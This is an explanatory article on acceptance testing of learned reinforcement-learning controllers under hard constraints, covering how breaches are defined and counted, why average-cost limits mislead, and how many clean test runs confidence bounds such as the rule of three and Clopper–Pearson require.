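# Acceptance testing of learned controllers with hard constraints

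## What is being accepted, and what decision do the tests serve?

A learned controller is software that steers a physical or industrial process using a policy it learned in training, whereas a conventional controller follows rules that an engineer wrote. The policy maps observations, such as temperatures, flows and equipment states, to actions, such as a setting for a valve, fan or compressor. In acceptance testing, which comes between training and service, the operator runs the finished controller under many conditions, mostly in simulation, and uses the results to decide whether to let it act on the real process. Hard constraints, which are limits on the process state or the action that must hold at every moment and not only on average, make that decision difficult. A breach is any event in which the process crosses one of these limits.

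### How training produces a controller

Most learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, which is organised trial and error. The algorithm starts with a poor policy and applies its actions to the process or to a simulator. After each action it receives the new state and a reward, which is a number that scores the result. It then adjusts the policy to make actions that lead to more total reward more likely, and repeats this many thousands of times. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, stress that the learned policy is a mapping from states to actions, not a fixed sequence of actions, so the controller outputs an action for any state it meets, including states nobody thought about. A neural network usually stores either this mapping or the estimates the controller uses to choose an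 action.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail a learned controller on real equipment. DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane let it run the chiller plants (the machines that make cold water for air conditioning) of a university campus and a mixed commercial building. Every five minutes it took in 50 readings and chose values for 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. Ten neural networks predicted how each of up to 100,000 candidate actions would affect energy use and the constrained readings. The controller discarded candidates that looked likely to break a limit and, 95% of the time, chose the remaining one with the best predicted energy use. In three-month trials at the two sites, it used about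 9% and 13% less energy than Trane's rule-based controller (known in the industry as a Sequence of Operations).

Such trials are still fairly rare. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the algorithms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the Trane work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's earlier data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, though Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one Google used there. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% in one production data centre. Operators who want to accept a learned controller today mostly cannot rely on years of service by similar ones, so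 acceptance has to depend more on the tests.

### What a tester loses

An engineer can read a Sequence of Operations and see which conditions to test. For example, it might have a rule that starts a second chiller above a certain load, so the tester can check the system's response just below and just above that load. A neural network has no such written rules because its behaviour is determined by thousands of numerical weights, and it can score well on the usual measures while still having a basic fault.

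In the Trane project, most of the historical data came from the rule-based controller, which made the same choices over and over, so the networks could predict energy use well from the state of the plant alone. When the team varied an action in the input, the prediction often did not change. The model's prediction error was acceptable, but it was close to useless for choosing actions. Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the response with what they expected from physics and plant experience. They collected a few dozen of these expected relationships, and the combined score on them became the main test of whether to deploy a new model.

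The other loss is predictability in conditions outside the training data. Bloor and colleagues explain that an algorithm learning only from logged data must estimate the value of state–action pairs that the log does not contain. Some of those estimates will be too favourable, and training then steers the policy towards the overestimated actions. A thermostat may fail to keep up on an exceptionally hot day, but everyone knows it will run the cooling flat out, whereas nobody can say in advance what a learned controller will do. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) describes one partial remedy, which is to make models respect the known direction of physical effects (more coolant flow never lowers cooling power). This excludes some spurious correlations that could lead to unsafe recommendations and narrows the range of odd behaviour, but it does not make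 the controller interpretable.

### The cooling example

In an invented example, a learned controller cools a room full of computer equipment, where the air temperature must stay below 27 °C. The controller observes the room temperature, the outdoor temperature, the heat load and the time of day, and it sets the cooling power once a minute. Its reward is the electricity it saves. One test episode is one simulated day, or 1,440 one-minute steps. If the operator rejects the learned controller or switches it out, a simpler fallback controller takes over. The fallback is an ordinary thermostat that applies full cooling above 24 °C and none below 22 °C. This kind of set-up is ordinary. For example, *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) studies deployment decisions using a papermaking simulator that runs in episodes of 480 one-minute steps, with conventional control as the fallback.

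### Constraints on the average and constraints at every step

The standard mathematical frame for learning under constraints is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds to the reward $r_t$ at each step a separate cost $c_t$, which measures harm. In the version for episodes of fixed length $H$, which *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the task is to find the policy that solves

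$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\Big] \le \kappa .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all episodes the policy could produce, and $\kappa$ is the permitted cost. In the cooling example, let $c_t$ be 1 for every minute at or above 27 °C and 0 otherwise, and let $\kappa$ be 1. The constraint then permits an average of one minute of overheating per day. A controller that overheats the room for one minute every day satisfies it. So does a controller that keeps the room below 27 °C on 99 days out of 100 but overheats it for 100 minutes on the other day, even though this may well destroy equipment.

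A hard constraint on the room instead requires $T_t < 27$ °C for every minute $t$ of every day, and both controllers fail it. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) makes the general point that even the optimal solution of the average problem can contain individual runs that break the limit, and Bloor and colleagues call constraints on the average "typically insufficient for most engineering systems". A chance constraint lies between an average constraint and a hard one. It requires the whole run to stay safe with probability at least $1-\delta$, for some small $\delta$. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) distinguishes it from both.

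Setting $\kappa$ to zero does not guarantee in practice that a trained controller will never breach a constraint. Costs cannot be negative, so a true average of zero would mean that breaches have probability zero. But a training algorithm only estimates the average from a finite number of episodes, and an estimate of zero is compatible with a breach that happens once in ten thousand days. An acceptance test has the same problem. It can support a claim that $\delta$ is small, but no number of simulated days without a breach can show that $\delta$ is zero.

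Some hard constraints need no such statistics. The Trane controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. Software can check an action before sending it, so the team could guarantee the action constraints. They could not guarantee the sensor constraints, because whether a future water temperature stays within its limit depends on the weather and on the lasting effects of earlier actions. The 27 °C limit also applies to a future temperature, so the evidence that the controller will meet it has to come from tests.

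### How designers impose constraints

The simplest method is a penalty, a large negative reward for every breach. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that an agent with a penalty of −100 for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere. Lagrange multipliers are in effect penalties whose weight is adjusted during training. The weight rises while the measured cost exceeds $\kappa$ and falls afterwards, so the result is still a constraint on the average. A safety filter works during operation, checking each proposed action and replacing any it classifies as unsafe. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), the replacement is the nearest action in the safe set. The filter can be no more reliable than the model that determines which actions are safe. The last method is a fallback controller. In the Trane buildings, this was the Sequence of Operations,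 which took over automatically when the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no acceptable action. People on either side could also switch out the learned controller by hand.

The test therefore applies to the whole assembly of controller and filter. Passing with the filter on does not show that the controller would pass without it, and changing the filter's model changes the system being tested.

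### Two kinds of seed

Both training and testing use random numbers, and a seed is the number that makes a random sequence repeatable. The training seed fixes the network's starting weights, the order of the data and the exploratory actions in one training run. Changing it gives a different controller, even if every setting stays the same. Jang and colleagues used this to produce about 500 distinct policies to study, training each of 18 combinations of settings with 28 seeds. The environment seed fixes the conditions of one episode. In the cooling example, it determines the day's weather, the heat load, the sensor noise and the temperature at midnight.

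Tests of a training recipe are easy to confuse with tests of a single controller, because research papers often report results "over five seeds" and usually mean five training runs, which test the recipe. An operator installs one controller and wants to know how it behaves over many days, so acceptance requires testing that controller on many environment seeds.

### Training, validation, acceptance

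Environment seeds no longer give a fair test of a controller once a team has used them to select or tune it. Suppose a team has twenty candidate controllers, each of which would overheat the room on 2% of days, and runs each on 100 simulated days. Each candidate has a 13% chance of a clean record ($0.98^{100}$). If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the twenty has a clean record is about 94%. The team would pick that one, though it is no safer than the others and its record is due to luck. The work therefore needs three stages with separate seeds: training, validation and acceptance. The team compares and tunes candidates during validation, then runs the acceptance test on held-out seeds with the controller frozen (the exact version submitted, with no further training).

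Benchmark evaluations serve another purpose. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) averages reward and cost over 10 episodes to compare learning algorithms on industrial planning problems. Ten episodes are reasonable for ranking algorithms in the deterministic cases it studies, but far too few to rule out rare constraint breaches.

Freezing matters because a little more training can make a controller worse. In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) saved versions of a simulated landing controller during training and tested each on up to 100 new episodes. They count only runs made after the freeze as evidence for approval. The version saved after 7 million training steps landed safely 94.1% of the time, and the one saved after 8 million steps 87.2%. With so few episodes, chance could explain much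 of that drop. Even so, testing the first version would not justify confidence in the second.

The Trane team retrained its controller every day on the latest data, so an acceptance verdict on one day's version does not strictly cover the next day's. The operator can either retest every version or accept the retraining procedure together with an automatic check that each new version must pass. It is harder to gather evidence about the procedure and check than about a single version.

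A controller that passes its tests can be given control in stages. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, describes a path that starts in simulation and moves to "shadow mode", where the controller receives live data and operators log its actions without carrying them out. The next stage is supervised control of a non-critical part of the plant.

### The possible decisions and their costs

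Jiang and Yang allow three outcomes at any point in testing: approve, reject, or continue with more episodes. Jang and colleagues use deploy, no-deploy and abstain, where abstaining hands the process to the fallback. The operator of the cooling room can therefore approve the learned controller, reject it and send it back for more training, run more test days, or stop testing without a verdict and stay with the thermostat. The thermostat runs the room under every option except approval, so caution does not leave the process idle, as it would for a new process with no working controller.

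False approval means accepting a controller whose true breach rate is above the permitted level, which can lead to an overheated room. False rejection means turning away a controller that was good enough and losing the energy savings, perhaps something like the 9–13% in the Trane buildings. If the learned controller saves 40 dollars of electricity a day and one overheating costs 20,000 dollars in equipment, it loses money if it overheats the room more often than once in 500 days. An operator could treat that as the highest breach rate worth considering, but breaches can't be weighed against savings in this way where a limit protects people.

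Jiang and Yang control only the risk of false approval and leave false rejection to later work. The priority seems right, but a decision rule must also account for false rejection, since a tester who rejects everything never approves a bad controller. Rejecting a learned controller also doesn't prevent breaches that the fallback would commit, such as when a thermostat cannot hold 27 °C on the hottest day of the year. In the Trane trials, the fallback Sequence of Operations also broke the agreed limits at times, partly because the team had set some of them too tight.

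## What counts as a breach, and how should breaches be counted?

To compare a controller with a permitted breach rate, an operator needs a rule for counting breaches in a temperature log. Suppose the cooling room must stay below 27 °C, and the temperature reaches 27.1 °C at 14:00, stays there for five minutes, dips to 26.9 °C for one minute and then climbs back for another ten. A tester could reasonably record this as one breach, two breaches or fifteen minutes in breach. A team that chooses between these after seeing the results will be tempted to pick whichever makes its controller look best, so the test plan should fix the rule beforehand. For example, a breach could begin with the first reading at or above 27 °C and end once the room has stayed below 27 °C for 15 minutes. Under that rule, the tester would record one breach here.

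The breach count also depends on which readings the tester uses. In simulation the tester has both the true room temperature and the noisy sensor value, and the true temperature is the one that damages equipment. The sampling interval matters too, because the count misses any crossing that starts and ends between two readings. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) trained a controller for a simulated nuclear plant on a fast model that kept only every fifth time step. That is a sensible way to speed up training, but an acceptance test on such a model could miss short breaches.

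### Steps, days and operating hours

Suppose the cooling controller runs for 1,000 simulated days and has one five-minute breach on each of ten days. The same log gives four quite different numbers.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps in breach | 50 of 1,440,000 minutes | 0.0035% |
| Share of days with a breach | 10 of 1,000 days | 1% |
| Breaches per operating hour | 10 in 24,000 hours | 0.00042, or one every 2,400 hours |
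| Chance of at least one breach in a year | $1 - 0.99^{365}$ | 97% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise that the room was within its limit 99.9965% of the time. The operator should still expect the room to overheat three or four times a year. (These are rates in the test. How close they are to the true rates depends on the number of test days.)

The 97% figure is based on the assumption that every day has the same 1% chance of a breach, independent of the day before. Hot days tend to come in runs, so real breaches would probably cluster. The long-run average would still be 3.65 a year, but more years would have no breaches and the bad years would have more.

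Calculating the share of days with a breach from the share of steps requires knowing how the breaches were spread across days. If all 50 minutes had fallen on a single day, only 0.1% of days would hold a breach, and the chance of at least one in a year would be 31%. If they had fallen one minute at a time on 50 different days, 5% of days would hold a breach, and at least one within the year would be practically certain. Treating each minute as an independent draw gives a breach on 4.9% of days, nearly five times the share in the log.

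The per-episode rate depends on the length of the episode. A controller that breaches on 1% of days, independently, breaches in 6.8% of weeks, so a rate of "1% of episodes" is hard to interpret unless the tester states how long an episode lasts. A rate per operating hour avoids this problem and suits a process that never stops. It should use only the hours when the learned controller was in charge. If the fallback controlled the room for half the test, dividing by all the hours halves the learned controller's apparent breach rate.

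For a hard constraint, the share of episodes with at least one breach seems the best main measure, since an episode either meets the limit or fails it. The share of steps in breach is also worth reporting as a measure of total time in breach, but it is a poor criterion for passing.

### How bad each breach was

One minute at 27.1 °C and an hour at 35 °C each count as one breach, although they do very different damage. Sun and colleagues faced this problem with a power-plant controller that had to follow changes in electricity demand while keeping two temperatures within limits. Their training cost was 1 when a temperature was outside its limit, however large the excess, and 0 otherwise. In evaluation, they also measured the mean distance beyond the limit and the mean share of each run spent in breach. Over 30 test episodes, their preferred controller spent 0.15% of the time in breach, compared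 with 37% for a version trained with a weak fixed penalty.

These measures still leave out the number of episodes that contained a breach. The test had 30 episodes of 2,250 steps each, so 0.15% is about 100 steps. Those steps could all fall in one episode or be spread across all 30, so the per-episode breach rate could be anywhere from 3% to 100%.

Averaging the distance over all runs, including the clean ones, causes a similar problem. If each of the ten breaches in the cooling room peaks at 29 °C, 2 °C over the limit, the average over 1,000 days is 0.02 °C, which looks negligible. The typical excess among the breaches alone, together with the largest excess, is more useful.

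Duration is the time from the start of a breach to its end. Recovery time continues until the process is back in its normal range and stays there, for example below 25 °C for half an hour. A room that spends five minutes above 27 °C and the next three hours at 26.8 °C has had a short breach and a slow recovery, and any extra heat load in those three hours could push it above 27 °C again.

### What an average cost hides

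Safe reinforcement learning papers commonly limit the average cost per episode to 25. If ninety test episodes have a cost of 0 and ten have a cost of 200, the average is 20, so the controller passes despite serious breaches in a tenth of its episodes.

Results from simulated driving resemble this invented case. In *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used the same recipe to train five controllers to drive a race car along a walled track, then tested each for 20 episodes. The mean cost across all 100 episodes was 24.94, just inside the limit of 25, but 18 episodes had costs above 25, and 8 of those had costs above 100. Three of the five controllers had averages above the limit (about 26, 27 and 53), while the other two, at 8 and 10, pulled the overall mean below it. An operator who installed one of the five at random would more likely than not have got one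 that failed even the average test. The 18% figure still understates breaches of a hard constraint, because an episode with a cost of 10 also involved contact with something.

Ranking controllers by average cost can even put them in the wrong order. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports final results for four training methods on a simulated swimming robot. Average costs ranged from 16.8 to 22.4, and violation rates from 12% to 38%. The method with the lowest average cost did not have the lowest violation rate, and the method with the 38% violation rate had a lower average cost than one with a 28% rate.

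An average limit can protect a hard constraint if it is tight enough. If the cost $c_t$ is again 1 for each step in breach, an episode of $H$ steps satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{at least one breach}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\Big],$$

because every episode with a breach adds at least 1 to the sum. Sun and colleagues use this inequality to replace a requirement that the whole run stay safe, which is hard to train on directly, with a stricter one on expected cost. In the cooling example the expected cost is 0.05 minutes a day, so the inequality guarantees a breach on no more than 5% of days. The log shows 1%, and the gap is there because each breach lasted five minutes. To guarantee 1% this way, the limit would have to be 0.01 minutes a day. A limit of 25 guarantees nothing, since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

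### Several constraints at once

Suppose the cooling room has a second hard constraint, that the air blown into it must stay above 15 °C so water doesn't condense on the equipment. In tests, the room overheats on 1% of days and the air is too cold on 1% of days. These are marginal rates, meaning each counts breaches of a single constraint. The operator wants the joint rate, the share of days on which the controller breaches at least one constraint.

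The breach rates of individual constraints don't determine the joint rate, which is the share of days with at least one breach. If a controller breaches each of two constraints on 1% of days, the joint rate is 1% when both breaches always fall on the same days and 2% when they never do. If the breaches are independent, it is 1.99% ($1 - 0.99 \times 0.99$). This hardly matters with two constraints, but the Trane plants had 24 constraints on sensor readings. If a controller breached each of those on 1% of days, the joint rate could be anything from 1% to 24%, and assuming independence would give 21%.

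Independence is a poor assumption in a physical plant. One failed pump can push several readings over their limits together, and the estimate based on the product then overstates how often at least one limit is breached. Avoiding one breach can also cause another. If a controller cools so hard to avoid overheating that the air gets too cold, one kind of breach replaces the other and the estimate is too low.

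A tester who kept the full logs can simply count the days on which any constraint failed. Someone who has only the failure rate for each constraint can add those rates to get an upper bound on the share of days with any failure. This is called the union bound, and it can be much higher than the true share.

The union bound gets much looser when it covers time steps as well as constraints. Kushwaha and Biron (2026) give an example in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*. Their safety filter predicts the effect of each action with an approximate model and keeps an extra margin to allow for the model's errors. They set the margin from errors measured on 2,000 held-out samples. For the margin to be large enough throughout 1,000 steps and for two constraints, with 98% probability, the union bound requires a failure chance of at most $0.02 / (1{,}000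 \times 2)$, or one in 100,000, for each step and constraint. A sample of 2,000 cannot establish anything rarer than about one in 2,000, so no finite margin meets this requirement. They estimate that it would take about 100,000 samples. One day in the cooling room has 1,440 steps and two constraints, which is more step–constraint pairs than in their example. Counting whole days avoids the problem, because the tester observes directly whether each day was clean.

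### Breaches in training and breaches in the finished controller

Many published breach figures describe training, not the finished controller. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, define violation frequency as the share of training epochs (blocks of training between updates) in which the average episode cost exceeds the limit, leaving out the first 30% of training. An epoch with ninety episodes at a cost of 0 and ten at 200 averages 20, so it would count as safe under any limit of 20 or more. Their "time to safety" is the number of epochs until the average drops back below the limit, not the duration of a breach in operation, such as how many minutes a room stays too hot.

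Zhang and colleagues also report the proportion of violations during training, which ranges from 29% to 81% across the methods and two robot-driving tasks. The controller changes throughout training, so these percentages combine violations by many different controllers, most of which nobody would install. The separate figures for the finished swimming-robot controllers are much closer to what acceptance testing requires.

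The total number of breaches during training matters when a controller learns on real equipment, because each breach can do damage. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) plots this running total against the number of training steps. When a controller learns in simulation, the breaches do no physical damage, and their total is very little help in predicting how the frozen version will behave.

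Tetteh and Fleming found a case in which a training advantage disappeared in testing. On a task in which a simulated car must reach a goal among hazards, their method finished two million steps of training with a mean cost of 25.6, against 43.0 for the standard method. In 600 test episodes per method, the cost exceeded 100 in 11.3% of episodes with their method and 12.5% with the standard one, which is no detectable difference. The controllers chose actions partly at random during training, in order to explore, but not during testing, which may explain some of the change.

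Plots can also mislead by leaving out outliers. The case study in the documentation of OmniSafe, a software library that all three of these groups used, compares algorithms by the distribution of episode costs over the whole of training, and lists the maximum violation as one of the things to look at. But according to both captions, the plots omit data points more than three standard deviations away. This may make them easier to read, but it is wrong for rare breaches. In the 1,000-day cooling test, where a clean day has a cost of 0 and a breach day a cost of 5, the mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation about 0.5. Every breach day is roughly ten standard deviations from the mean, so the plot would show no breaches at all.

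If every clean episode has a cost of 0 and every breach episode has the same cost, however large, the filter removes every breach when fewer than 10% of episodes have one. An acceptance report should keep all the points. If a few extreme points compress the rest of the plot, the report can use a logarithmic axis or list the breaches separately.

### Controllers that stay safe by doing little

A car that stays parked has no collisions, and Tetteh and Fleming's main result shows how hard it can be to tell this apart from safe driving. Their method starts from a standard algorithm with a limit on average cost. It adds a reward bonus based on how closely the simulated view matches text descriptions of desirable driving, as scored by the image-text model CLIP. In the densest traffic on the largest map, they trained ten controllers with each method and tested every one for 50 episodes. With the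 bonus, the share of episodes with a cost above 100 fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, and the share above 25 from 39.2% to 26.0%.

However, 28.6% of the new method's episodes had zero cost and a return below 20, meaning that the controller collected very little reward, compared with 5.2% of the standard method's. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that passive behaviour may explain part of the improvement. If we leave out these low-return episodes, which by definition had no collisions, the shares above 100 become about 33% for the standard method and 27% for the new one, so the gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to about 6. This is a rough estimate of the effect of passivity, because some of the omitted episodes might have been safe with an active driver too.

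In this simulator, average return gives almost the same information as average cost with its sign reversed, since the two had a correlation of −0.995 across 36 of the runs. The new method's improvement in average return, from −653 to −468, is therefore not separate evidence of better driving. A useful task measure has to capture something else, such as distance covered or trips completed.

In Tetteh and Fleming's race-track tests, none of the 1,000 episodes completed even one of the route's seven stages. Across six training methods, average cost was strongly correlated with distance travelled (0.978), though two of the methods account for much of the correlation. The methods with low costs were mostly those whose cars hardly moved, so Tetteh and Fleming do not treat low cost on this track as evidence of safety.

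There are other reasons to read the traffic result cautiously. The test scenarios came from the training pool and were not held out. Repeating the same training set-up with five controllers gave 27.6%, compared with 19.4% originally. On the easiest setting, the new method raised the share of episodes above 100 from 14.0% to 32.7%.

In the cooling room, the passive strategy is to run the cooling at full power all day. The room never overheats, but the controller saves no electricity, which was the only reason to install it. A breach rate should therefore be reported with task performance on the same episodes. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots to play a touchdown game against an opponent, reports both the share of episodes without a violation and the share of games won. For the cooling room, the equivalent would be the share of days without a breach and the electricity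 saved relative to the thermostat. The operator could also set a minimum saving, below which the controller fails whatever its breach rate.

### Interventions by the safety filter

A safety filter replaces an action because it predicts a breach, not because one has occurred, and the prediction may be wrong. Counting interventions as breaches would therefore penalise a cautious filter that replaces many harmless actions. Leaving interventions out of the record is worse, because readers then can't tell how much the absence of breaches is due to the filter.

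Suppose two cooling controllers each complete 1,000 days of testing without a breach, but the filter replaces 10 dangerous actions by the first and 20,000 by the second. In service, a drifting sensor causes the filter to miss one dangerous action in a thousand. If each miss leads to a breach, the expected number of breaches over the next 1,000 days is 0.01 for the first controller and 20 for the second. Only the intervention counts showed this difference during the test, because the breach counts were identical.

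Interventions also vary in size. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) observes that most existing filters either pass an action unchanged or override it. A simple count of interventions gives a 1% cut in cooling power the same weight as a switch from off to full. The log should also record how far the filter moved each action.

Sometimes the filter can't find a safe action, for example when the room is heating up with the cooling already at maximum. Kushwaha and Biron's filter chooses the action closest to the proposed one that meets a safety condition, and if none exists it relaxes the condition by an amount called slack. Positive slack, they note, means the filter is not enforcing its strict condition at that step, so they report how often slack is positive and how large it is separately from breaches. On two tasks that involve balancing a pole on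 a cart, their controllers had no breaches. On simulated running robots, the filter needed slack often and its benefit was limited. A minute with slack may end without a breach, but the tester shouldn't credit the filter with preventing one.

For every minute, the log needs to record the action the controller proposed, the action the plant carried out, any slack, which controller was in charge and the true temperature. This helps engineers fix the system as well as count breaches. If the filter didn't intervene before a breach, its model failed to predict the danger. If the filter was already overriding the controller when the breach began, it probably acted too late, or the plant had no cooling power left. Both kinds of breach count, as does one that happens after the fallback has taken over.

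## How many test runs does a breach-rate claim need?

Once the test plan defines a breach, each test day either has a breach or is clean. As the example of the twenty candidates showed, a controller that overheats the room on 2% of days can still have 100 clean test days in a row by luck. The tester therefore needs to know the highest true breach rate that is plausible given the test results, and how many test days it takes to bring that upper limit below the permitted rate.

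### A clean record

Let $p$ be the true share of days with a breach. If the days are independent, the chance of $n$ clean days out of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The upper confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance has fallen to some small $\alpha$, usually 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = \alpha, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1-\alpha^{1/n}.$$

After 100 days without a breach, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the controller's daily breach rate is no higher than 2.95%, because a controller with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record.

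To plan a test, the tester solves the same equation for $n$ and rounds up:

$$n = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

Ruling out a breach rate of 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 runs without a breach. In general, ruling out a rate $p$ takes $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$ such runs. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-2.996$, so $n$ is roughly $3/p$. Equivalently, $n$ runs without a breach rule out breach rates above about $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. Ruling out a rate one-tenth as large therefore takes about ten times as many runs.

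If the operator of the cooling room wants to claim less than one breach day a year on average, $p$ is $1/365$ and the claim needs 1,092 clean days, just under three simulated years. The break-even rate from the earlier cost example, one overheating in 500 days, needs 1,497 clean days. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, reach the same figure for software that estimates the age of shop customers, where the serious error is taking a child for an adult. They round it up to 1,500 and treat the formula as a rule of thumb.

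They also choose the software's cut-off age after the test, at whatever value lets it pass, and warn that this could make the result optimistic. Doing the same in the cooling room would mean tightening the safety filter until all 1,092 days show no breaches, then using those same days as evidence about the tightened filter.

The 95% describes the test procedure, not the particular controller. If a supplier submits only controllers with a true breach rate just above 1%, about one in twenty will pass the 299-day test, and all of those approvals will be false.

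### Allowing a few breaches

Insisting on a clean record is hard on good controllers. One with a true breach rate of 0.1%, ten times better than a limit of 1%, still fails the 299-day test 26% of the time. The test plan can instead allow up to $k$ breach days, at the price of a longer test. The bound is then the value of $p$ at which the chance of $k$ or fewer breach days falls to $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{n-j}=\alpha .$$

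With $k=0$, this is the equation for a clean record. The solution for general $k$ is called the Clopper–Pearson bound. It has no simple closed form, but it equals the $1-\alpha$ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$, which any statistics package can compute. For the earlier log with ten breach days in 1,000, the observed rate is 1% and the 95% upper bound is 1.69%.

The table gives the total number of test days needed at 95% confidence.

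| Breach rate to rule out | No breach days | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.27% (one day a year) | 1,092 | 1,730 | 2,296 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

The first entry in the bottom row is equivalent to 82 years of daily runs. A simulator that takes one second per day can finish them in a little over eight hours, but nobody could test the real plant for that long.

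A controller with a true breach rate of 0.1% passes the 299-day test 74% of the time, the 473-day test 92% and the 628-day test 97%. A controller with a 1% rate passes each test about 5% of the time. The longer tests therefore reduce false rejections without adding false approvals, provided the tester chooses which test to run before starting.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues still prefer to allow no failures when testing takes few resources. They argue that allowing some failures confuses errors the software may make with bad samples in the test set. That worry seems fair for a simulator too. A tester who suspects that simulator faults will cause some breaches would do better to write down beforehand how to recognise such faults than to allow two breaches and hope that this covers them.

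*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents an acceptance test, based on the Clopper–Pearson bound, for controllers that a supplier delivers as a sealed program. An episode fails if the controller misses its task or exceeds a cost budget, which is looser than a hard constraint. Showing a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two.

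GS and colleagues used far more episodes in their experiments, 10,000 at each of nine levels of disturbance to the sensor readings and actions. At one level, a controller for a simulated walking robot failed in 4.64% of episodes, but they rejected it because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.14%. They had divided the permitted error by nine to keep the overall confidence at 90% across all nine bounds. A single 90% bound from the same episodes would have been about 4.9%, and the controller would have passed. A test plan that makes separate claims about hot days, sensor faults and pump failures also has to divide the permitted error among them.

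Their results also show why counting bad episodes is more efficient than bounding an average cost. On a navigation task without disturbances, 10,000 episodes gave a failure rate of 2.87% with an upper bound of 3.28%, and an average cost of 29.3 with an upper bound of 44.3. The cost bound is so loose because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of possible costs and so has to allow for rare episodes with very high costs.

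### Operating hours and distances

The same reasoning works for a rate per operating hour. If breaches occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, their number in $t$ hours follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives the clean time needed:

$$t = -\frac{\ln \alpha}{\lambda}.$$

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 uses the same formula with distance in place of time. It covers hazards that arise when a driver-assistance system misjudges a situation even though no part is broken. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) work through the standard's example of an automatic emergency brake in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. The permitted rate of unintended braking comes from rear-end collision statistics, and the formula converts that rate into the distance the test fleet must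 drive without any unintended braking.

In the cooling room, one breach a year is a rate of 1 in 8,760 hours. At 95% confidence, the formula gives 26,243 hours without a breach, or 1,093 days. Counting in whole days gave 1,092, which is close because breaches are rare. The multiplier is 3.00 if the plan allows no breaches, 4.74 if it allows one, and 6.30 if it allows two.

The standard sets no minimum confidence. Betschinske and colleagues put the confidence in its example at 67%, and say that moving to 99% would multiply the distance by 4.6. Those two figures don't quite match, since a factor of 4.6 corresponds to a starting point of 63%. Either level is low, because at 63% the operator could claim "less than one breach a year" after a single clean year, and a controller that breaches once a year on average would pass 37% of the time.

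### Approval with a Beta prior

Bayesian analysis can give the probability that a controller meets the limit, which a confidence bound can't. It needs a prior, a probability distribution for the true breach rate before the test. The landing-controller study by Jiang and Yang shows how this works in an acceptance test.

They took twelve frozen versions of simulated landing controllers, ten from one common training algorithm (PPO) and two from another (SAC). A landing was safe if the craft touched down within limits on position, speed and pitch, with both legs in contact. The requirement was a true safe-landing probability $s$ of at least 95%. The prior was Beta(1, 1), which treats every value of $s$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $S$ safe and $F$ unsafe landings, the updated distribution is Beta($1+S$, $1+F$), and the approval probability is the part of it that lies above the requirement:

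$$q = \Pr(s \ge 0.95 \mid S, F).$$

Jiang and Yang recalculated $q$ after every landing. They approved a controller once $q$ reached 0.95, rejected it once $q$ fell to 0.05, made no decision before the 30th landing and stopped at the 100th.

The test rejected nine of the twelve controllers within 32 landings, since four unsafe landings in the first 30 are enough to lower the approval probability $q$ to 0.02. Two controllers were still undecided after 100 landings. One of these had a success rate of 95.7%, so a rule that only compared the observed rate with 95% would have approved it. Its approval probability was just 0.573, because its true success rate was only slightly more likely to be above 95% than below it. The only controller approved had a success rate of 99.0% and an approval probability of 0.9645.

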